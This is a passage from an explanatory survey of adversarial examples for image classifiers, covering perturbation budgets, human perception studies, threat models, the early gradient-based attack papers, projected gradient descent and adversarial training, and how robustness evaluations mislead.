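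The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is too large to keep perturbations invisible in photographs, although many later papers use a small norm as a proxy for invisibility. In a test for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted perturbed images more than half the time once ε reached 4/255, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare such perturbations with everyday edits. Perturbations of 8/255 averaged 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and 0.006 for saving it as a high-quality JPEG. The paper therefore calls the perturbations small but does not claim that they are invisible.

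The threshold also depends on the picture. In the ballot study, changes of up to 8/255 were imperceptible and those of 16/255 or more were noticeable. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cautions that pixel norms do not relate to human perception in a straightforward way, so no single ε could mark where changes become visible.

Goodfellow calls the focus on invisible perturbations a common misconception. He justifies norm balls as a way to label new inputs. If researchers assume that everything within ε of a labelled 4 is also a 4, they can test a classifier on inputs outside the dataset without asking anyone to label them. For this purpose, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class.

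How large a change the attacker may make depends on how close together images of different classes lie. Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images showing different digits in each norm, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He compared these pairs with an image of a 4 and a noisy copy of it.

| Pair | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 7, closest in ℓ0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
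| 7 and 9, closest in ℓ1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest in ℓ2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in ℓ∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Goodfellow bases his preference for ℓ∞ on the last row. He explains that an ℓ∞ limit stops the attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels to erase a stroke or draw a new one.

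The table also implies a ceiling on ε. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and the points in the overlap would need two labels. The closest 4 and 9 in ℓ∞ are 0.76 apart, so the ceiling for that pair is 0.38. In ℓ2 the closest pair is 2.83 apart, so the ceiling is 1.41. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* used an ℓ2 budget of 1.58 on MNIST, assuming that no two digits were closer than 3.24. At that budget the balls around Goodfellow's pair overlap, so no classifier can be robust on both images.

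### When the class changes inside the ball

Keeping the perturbation budget below this limit keeps the labels consistent with each other, but they can still be wrong, because an altered image of a 4 may stop looking like a 4 long before it matches any other image in the dataset.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies small changes that give an image a different true class without changing the classifier's answer. Ordinary attacks look for the reverse, a change that people ignore but that alters the classifier's answer.

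A certificate does not protect against a perturbation that changes the digit itself. It proves that the prediction is constant throughout the ball, so a classifier that labels the original image correctly must mislabel any image in the ball that shows a different digit. In an extreme case, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on MNIST can turn every image into the same flat grey, so a classifier with a certificate for every image would have to give them all the same label.

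The study also demonstrates a tradeoff between the two kinds of failure. Goodfellow's ℓ2 distances suggest how such a tradeoff can arise, since his closest 4 and 9 are nearer to each other than the noisy 4 is to its original. A ball large enough to include the noisy 4 may also include a 9, and if it does, a classifier that is constant on the ball gets the 9 wrong. A smaller ball leaves out the noisy 4, so the classifier can get that image wrong without losing robust accuracy.

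*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against the long-held general assumption that a budget of 8/255 never changes what a CIFAR-10 photograph shows. The team trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and collected the 2,629 test images on which it failed. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified the attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, some of which showed no clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer.

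If people got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the team, and they also misread some of the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, which are tiny. But even a few per cent of bad labels matters when researchers compete over gains of one or two points.

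Researchers probably didn't notice earlier that small perturbations can change what people see, because attacks on ordinary networks don't lead to such images. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) generated small perturbations with two kinds of network. Perturbations from standard networks barely changed people's answers. Those from networks trained to resist attacks strongly changed what people reported seeing, and could steer them towards a chosen category. Both kinds were always within the ball of allowed perturbations. As classifiers become more robust, a growing share of the attacks that still work on them also work on people.

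Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures that attacks on his defence had altered within 8/255, along with a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. This is weak evidence, since it involved only two pictures and a short list of options, but it agrees with the larger studies.

### How researchers pick a number

With three reasons that imply different budgets, one might expect papers to argue for their choice of ε. Mostly they use whatever earlier papers used. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) says that, as far as its authors know, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. It proposes to derive them from the attacker's success rate:

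η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack with budget ε) / (clean accuracy).

One picks a target for η and looks for the ε that produces it. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 90% and the target is 0.5, the right ε lowers its accuracy under attack to 45%. This helps in comparing training methods because it makes tests on different datasets about equally hard, but it also makes the budget depend on how weak a classifier is. The formula does not account for whether the altered inputs still belong to their original class.

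Others keep the customary numbers and check whether their conclusions depend on them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 for medical images and repeated the main comparison at 8/255. Its robust models were slightly less accurate when trained for the larger budget, but the overall trends were the same. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports results for 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Such checks don't show which budget is right.

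### Whether real attackers have a budget

Gilmer and colleagues object to limiting attackers by a perturbation budget, at least when a paper presents the work as security research. They ask what attackers of real systems can submit, and sort the possibilities into five kinds.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, with changes that nobody can detect | none found |
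| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks real to a person | a disguise that gets a banned person past both cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries a certain content or function | spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
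| Unconstrained input: anything at all | a face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Limiting the attacker to a small norm ball comes closest to requiring an indistinguishable perturbation, the one kind of change for which "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no convincing real case. An attacker often benefits from being hard to notice, but if subtle changes fail, the attacker can make a bigger change or start from a different image. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with an odd border around the picture.

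Papers on defences often mention an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats the classifier every time. Wind also knocks signs over, so designers of self-driving cars have to account for missing signs anyway.

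They add that norm balls are a poor model even of indistinguishable changes. If an attacker shifts a picture sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will notice, but for most images the shift is a large perturbation in every p-norm. At a sharp edge between black and white, it changes a pixel by the full 255 steps. Increasing ε until the ball includes the shifted picture would also let in images that look obviously different. (Some certificates cover shifts and rotations directly, without a norm ball.)

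Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, doesn't dispute that norm balls are a poor model of real attacks. In his lecture he calls them a toy game and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. The rules are clear, a computer can score the results, and defenders have found the game extremely hard to win. In a footnote to the joint paper, he defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security.

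Carlini and colleagues argue that although robustness in a norm ball doesn't imply robustness against realistic attackers, a classifier that fails in the ball will almost certainly fail against them too. This is convincing if the attacker can make every change that the ball allows, as someone who uploads an image file can. It is weaker if the attacker has to hold a printed sign up to a camera and cannot set individual pixels.

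Another reason to study a toy problem is the hope that its solutions will be useful elsewhere. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea would solve the norm-ball problem and also work on inputs that are harder to score, but by 2018 he was disappointed. The best defences came from training directly for the norm ball, and they were not robust to perturbations outside it.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the leading MNIST defence of the time, which was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Their attack changed only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps from any bright pixel. The digits stayed readable, but the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed six tries to cause an error. A larger budget would not have solved the problem, because any norm ball big enough to include the background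 attack also includes images of other digits.

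## How the first gradient-based papers described the threat

The practice of perturbing an input within a fixed distance comes largely from three papers written in 2013 and 2014. All three use gradients to find inputs that a classifier gets wrong, but they start from different problems. Battista Biggio's group wanted to know how easily malware could get past a detector. Christian Szegedy's group was studying what neural networks learn. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then tried to explain why these inputs fool networks, and to train networks against them without much extra computation.

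### Getting malware past a detector

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes a classifier that labels an input x legitimate if its score g(x) is below zero and malicious otherwise. The attacker has a malicious file x⁰ and wants a modified version x that the classifier labels legitimate.

A score just below zero would be enough, but the defender could then catch the file by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore wants the lowest score available:

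minimise g(x) such that d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance that suits the application and d_max is the budget. For spam, d might count the words that the spammer changes, because too many changes would destroy the message.

"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (2013) considers two levels of attacker knowledge. Perfect knowledge is the white-box case. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the type of classifier and which features it uses, but has neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, labels it by querying the target classifier, trains a surrogate classifier on the labelled data, and attacks the surrogate.

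The attack itself is gradient descent on the input. The program takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, moves back to the edge of the permitted region if it has gone beyond d_max, and repeats until the score stops falling. (Projected gradient descent, now a standard attack, works in much the same way.)

Descent can go wrong where there are few training data, because training hardly constrains the score there. The search may stop on a plateau where the classifier still calls the file malicious, or reach a point where the surrogate and the target disagree. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a density term, which rewards inputs that resemble known legitimate ones:

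minimise g(x) − (λ/n) × sum over i of k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over the n legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x equals xᵢ and decreases with distance, at a rate controlled by h. The weight of the term is λ. With λ = 0, the attack only lowers the score. A larger λ makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" first demonstrated the attack on a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary and as wide a margin as possible. The SVM was trained on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s. The attack could change an image's pixels by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, which is an ℓ1 distance of 19.6 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Without the density term, the SVM classified the altered 3 as a 7, though it looked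 only slightly like one. With the density term weighted at λ = 10, the altered image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

These changes are visible. The budget nearly equals the ℓ1 distance of 19.9 between Goodfellow's closest pair of different digits, so some of the permitted images may have no clear true class. This matters less for malware, because a malicious file stays malicious as long as it works, however different it looks.

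The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an embedded object is likely to corrupt the file. The budget d_max, which ranged from 0 to 50, was the maximum number of keywords the attacker could add. Biggio and colleagues measured how many malicious files the classifiers missed when they wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones.

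Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached a cap of 100. An attacker with a surrogate model trained on only 100 files did almost as well as one with perfect knowledge of the classifier.

Neural networks with one hidden layer looked much safer because of a weakness in the attack's search. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Adding the density term gave the search a direction to follow, and the attack then succeeded much more often against the same networks.

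A similar misjudgement had prompted the work. *Wild Patterns*, a 2017 retrospective by Biggio and Roli, describes a PDF malware detector that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built and attacked in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear SVM, which they attributed to its nonlinearity. Biggio's group suspected that the strategy suited only linear classifiers, and realised that the gradient would show which features to change in a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

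### Blind spots beside ordinary images

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to visualise what networks had learned, not to model an attacker. They looked for the smallest change that would move an image into another class. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes adversarial examples as a failure of local generalisation. Researchers had argued that deep networks could generalise to distant inputs, such as the same object from a new viewpoint, whose pixels may differ greatly from those of any training image. This argument assumed that networks also generalise locally, which is easier, so that for some small enough ε, a network would give the correct class of a training image x a high probability on every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. The experiments showed that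 this assumption fails even for changes too small to see.

Their search has no budget. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, it tries to

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that C(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

The loss is low when the network gives x + r the label l, and c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts against it. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, and repeated it with different values of c. (The paper looks for the smallest c that works. As the formula stands, though, a larger c gives a smaller perturbation, so one would want the largest.)

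This method would find the closest adversarial example if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search may miss the closest example, and the length of the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on the robust radius.

The table gives results for five MNIST classifiers. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

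| Classifier | Error on unmodified test images | Average distortion that brings accuracy to 0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Linear classifier on features from an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

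The accuracy was 0% because the method looks for a perturbation that works on each image. People were surprised by how small the perturbations were. A distortion of 0.06 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, roughly sixteen times as large, still left 51% of the digits correctly classified. On AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value.

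Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether examples made for one network would fool another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made for the first network caused an error rate of 5.9% on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The smaller perturbations probably transferred less well because they stop just beyond the first network's decision boundary, and the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place.

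"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that adversarial examples were not specific to one network or one training set. It described them as rare "pockets" that nevertheless lie close to almost every image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. It also acknowledged that their frequency was unknown.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reported the first deep network trained on adversarial examples, using a constantly refreshed pool of them mixed into the MNIST training data. The small network's test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when the outputs of the hidden layers were perturbed as well. These figures are for ordinary test images, and the paper does not report how well the new network resisted attack.

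Its final analysis does not involve a search at all. For each layer k, it computes a number Lₖ that limits how much the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs:

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖,

where φₖ is the function that the layer computes. A ReLU never increases distances, so Lₖ can be the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix stretches any vector. Multiplying these numbers over all the layers limits how far a perturbation can move the network's output.

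For AlexNet's eight layers with weights, the bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This is far too large to rule anything out, since a perturbation of length 0.001 could in principle move the output by 790. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also call such bounds very loose in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but that small enough bounds guarantee there are none. Later Lipschitz certificates use the same principle.

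The statistician Cosma Shalizi was not convinced that these bounds explained much. He presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and later posted his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He objected that a Lipschitz constant describes a whole function, while the puzzle concerns its behaviour near particular images. He guessed that training does exactly what its designers ask of it. Even ten million images leave large gaps around each one, and a network can achieve good average accuracy on such data without behaving smoothly in the gaps. He also wondered whether training on adversarial examples removed them or just moved them elsewhere.

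### Many small changes that add up

A month after Shalizi's talk, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are highly nonlinear.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a linear score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and may change each input by at most ε. As in the earlier example with three inputs, the best perturbation η moves every input by the full amount, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative: η = ε sign(w). (The paper leaves out the ε at this point, but its result includes it.) If the weights have an average size of m, the total increase is

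ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

With 784 inputs, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score rises by 9.8. With four times as many inputs it would rise by 39.2, although no single input has moved any further. (This assumes that the average weight stays the same as the number of inputs grows.)

Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers build them from parts that are nearly so, such as ReLUs, because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced w with the gradient of the loss at the image:

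η = ε sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget raises the loss more. One such classifier misclassified 1.6% of MNIST 3s and 7s before the attack and 99% after it, with ε = 0.25.

The method is only an approximation for a deep network, but it still worked well. The next table includes maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

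| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, after rescaling | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The last row comes from training with equal weight on the ordinary loss and the loss on a perturbed copy of each image. The program recomputed the perturbations as the network changed, which would have been very slow with L-BFGS. In a larger network, this training also reduced the error on unmodified images from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size did not help much, and error rates under the attack were still 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

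Adversarial training cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but another result in the same paper shows that 17.9% was not the worst case. Examples made for the original network, under the same budget, caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly higher than examples made from the trained network's own gradient. An attacker who knew the network's weights could have used either set, or a stronger one.

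Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task learn roughly similar weights, a direction that raises the loss of one will often raise the loss of another. They found that adversarial examples filled long, continuous stretches along the gradient-sign direction, which is evidence against the view that they lie in tiny pockets. They then tested two simpler classifiers on examples that had fooled a deep maxout network. When a shallow softmax classifier also got an example wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near certain stored points and is much less linear, did so for 54.3% of the examples it got wrong. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

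The RBF network also responded differently to the attack, getting 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong but with an average confidence of only 1.2% in those mistakes. However, such networks do not generalise well, and attempts to train deeper versions ended in high error on the training data.

### Who came first

In 2014, Shalizi suggested that somebody look for adversarial examples against a support vector machine. Biggio's group had published such examples the year before. Researchers in computer vision and computer security had been reading different papers, and they still give different dates for the start of the subject.

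Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning to 2004 and say that 2014 is the wrong start date. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could fool linear filters by changing a few words, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon continued that work. Biggio and Roli also say they were the first to show experimentally that adversarial examples transfer, because their 2013 attacks on a surrogate had worked on the real target. Surveys of computer vision often begin later. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), for example, dates the start of research on attacks and defences to the 2014 discovery by Szegedy and colleagues.

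The people involved disagree less than this suggests. Like NIST, Biggio and Roli treat the gradient attacks of 2013 as a parallel discovery. In a timeline for a talk, Goodfellow (2017) put both the spam work and Biggio's paper before Szegedy's. A year later, he called the two discoveries concurrent, noting that Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 and Szegedy's late that year, but that his own first written record of Szegedy's work was an email from 2012. He still credits Szegedy and colleagues with being the first to observe transfer.

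Biggio's group was the first to publish gradient attacks on neural networks, though its networks had a single hidden layer. Szegedy's group was the first to show that nearly invisible changes could fool large image classifiers, and this result drew most researchers to the subject.

### How a way of searching became a way of measuring

The three papers left later researchers with different attacks to build on.

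| | Evasion attack (2013) | L-BFGS attack (2013) | Fast gradient sign method (2014) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Can an attacker get past a detector? | Do networks generalise close to known images? | Why do these examples exist, and can training prevent them? |
| Held fixed | Maximum distance | The wrong label | Maximum change to each input |
| Sought | The lowest malicious score | The smallest perturbation | The highest loss, by a linear estimate |
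| Search | Many gradient steps | Repeated optimisation | One gradient step |

Modern attacks still fall into two families, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. The evasion attack and the fast gradient sign method are fixed-budget attacks, and the L-BFGS attack is a minimum-norm attack. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, is still used as a low-compute baseline, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and for benchmarks such as MNIST.

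Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about adversarial examples is that they should be minimally perturbed. The smallest perturbation is useful for studying how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker will use the whole budget to make the mistake as confident as possible. They recommend security evaluation curves, which plot accuracy under attack against the size of the budget. They believe a defender can use such a curve to be sure that accuracy will not fall by more than a certain amount if the perturbation stays below a certain size. But the curve is measured using a particular attack, and a better attack could lower it.

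Many early papers treated the output of an attack as though it were a property of the network. *DeepFool*, for instance, bases its measure of robustness on the robust radius and then estimates that radius with its own attack. It compared the three methods on LeNet, a small MNIST network, giving each perturbation's ℓ2 length as a fraction of the image's own length. The average was 0.20 for *DeepFool*, 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. A researcher who used only the last of these would have concluded that the same network was five times as robust. (The ℓ2 norm is unkind to a method designed for ℓ∞, but in ℓ∞ the figures were still 0.10 and 0.26.)

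*DeepFool* also reported that further training on fast-gradient-sign examples could reduce a network's robustness, as measured by its own attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported an improvement, but their training differed from *DeepFool*'s, which used only perturbed images. *DeepFool* suggests that these perturbations were large enough to change some of the digits.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) made the general criticism most clearly. Researchers would use an algorithm to find adversarial examples, train a network on them and then test it with the same algorithm, so the new network might have overfitted to that algorithm. The paper gives the work of Goodfellow and colleagues as an example, because it had not tested the trained network with more precise methods such as L-BFGS.

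Their own search uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear in the region around an image where no ReLU switches on or off. Within that region, linear programming can find the nearest input that receives the second-most-likely label. On a LeNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255, the fast gradient sign method found an adversarial example for one of the 10,000 test images, L-BFGS for 1.32% of them, and linear programming for 7.15%.

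They then trained copies of the network on examples from each of the two stronger methods and tested every copy with both.

| Network | Images fooled by L-BFGS | Images fooled by linear programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| After two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| After two rounds of training on linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the network's failures as measured by L-BFGS, but almost none as measured by linear programming. Shalizi's suspicion that such training might only move the adversarial examples around was nearly right. The linear-programming figures are not the true failure rates either, because Bastani and colleagues searched only one linear region around each image and tried only one wrong label.

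Weng and colleagues traced the problem to researchers confusing two reasons for studying adversarial examples, to build better attacks and to learn how robust a network is. A network's robustness should in principle not depend on any attack, but papers routinely used attack success rates and perturbation sizes to measure it. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) similarly criticises much of the literature for reporting accuracy under attack without distinguishing between upper and lower bounds.

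Two researchers who choose the same attack may still run different searches, because implementations vary. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a library of standard attacks, warned that when a model does well against an attack, the model might be robust or the attack might be poorly implemented. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 attack implementations and found five programming errors. It also reported that APGD, a well-known attack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. The scores measure how close each attack came to the best results of all the attacks compared, because the networks' true robustness was unknown.

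## What a failed attack shows about a classifier

A failed attack may mean that the norm ball contains no adversarial example, or only that the search missed one. It therefore proves much less than a successful attack, which shows that an adversarial example exists however crude the search was.

A failed attack may have missed an adversarial example, and there are too many possible images to check them all. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels in an 8-bit file, so up to 17^3,072 images, or about 10^3,780, are within the budget. An attack usually tries between one and several thousand of them.

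Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then fools it on 30 of those. Its empirical robust accuracy is 60%. The 30 failures are certain, so its robust accuracy can't be higher than 60%, but it could be as low as 0%.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defender has to show that no attack works. They also want researchers to combine attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. Suppose two attacks on the same 100 images each leave accuracy at 60%, and the second fools the classifier on 30 images that the first did not. The classifier is then right under both attacks on only 30 images, so its accuracy should be reported as 30%. An extra attack can lower this figure but never raise it.

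A failed attack is stronger evidence that no adversarial example exists if the attack was likely to find one that did. Researchers have therefore tried to build attacks that seldom miss, and most of these start from projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to attack networks and to train them. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works as follows:

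1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, x + δ.
3. Move every value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then check the label.

In symbols, one round is

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x + δ, y))),

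where "clip" limits every entry to the range from −ε to ε. (Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shortens δ to length ε if it has become longer.)

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with attacks of seven steps of 2/255 each and a budget of 8/255. Suppose one colour value starts at 5/255 above its original level and has a positive gradient. The value moves to 7/255 and then to 9/255, which the projection cuts to 8/255. By then the other 3,071 values have also moved, and the gradient for this one may have changed sign, which would move it back to 6/255. The fast gradient sign method can't make this kind of correction because it computes the gradient only once.

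The extra rounds lowered accuracy considerably. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that do well against the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

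The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the outer part is the defender's. A solution that keeps the maximum cross-entropy loss over the ball below 0.69 would guarantee that every image in the ball gets the right label, because a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half of the probability.

In practice, the program runs PGD on each training image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed copies. By Danskin's theorem, this also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked by PGD, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but in their experiments the loss under attack fell steadily anyway. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-round attack makes each training step require nine times as much computation.

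Adversarial training loses its guarantee in the inner step, because PGD returns the loss at the point where it stopped, and another point in the ball may have a higher loss. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, points out that training therefore reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which can be low even when the maximum is very high.

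Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack than PGD, with a large perturbation budget. The networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD. A network trained on PGD examples could in principle have the same weakness against some better attack.

### The claim about first-order attackers

A first-order attacker searches using only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attacker would find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attacker.

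Their main evidence came from restarting the attack. For five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were very close together, with no outliers, and they were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, so the loss seems to have many separate peaks of similar height.

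They also tried other attacks on their MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 rounds, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 rounds, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 rounds, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 rounds, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, 40 rounds | 94.0% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy, 100 rounds, 20 starts | 95.7% |

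None of the alternatives beat ordinary PGD, which supports the conjecture. But PGD's own result fell by nearly four points as the search got longer, and the table doesn't show where it would have stopped. (Losses can be close together and still lie on both sides of the level at which the label changes.)

Restarts also can't rule out a rare bad point, as Mądry and colleagues say. If one starting point in a million led to a much higher loss, 100,000 random starts would miss every such point about 90% of the time.

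Even if the conjecture is true, it predicts only what attackers who follow gradients will find, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether the ball contains any adversarial example at all. Mądry and colleagues compare their first-order attacker with the attacker in modern cryptography, who is limited to polynomial-time computation. The comparison seems generous, because attackers can choose methods that don't rely on gradients, but they can't simply decide to exceed a polynomial-time limit, which covers every efficient algorithm, including those that nobody has invented yet.

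The claim has still been a good forecast, though. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists their CIFAR-10 defence at 44.04% accuracy under a much stronger set of attacks, less than two points below the 45.8% they reported.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

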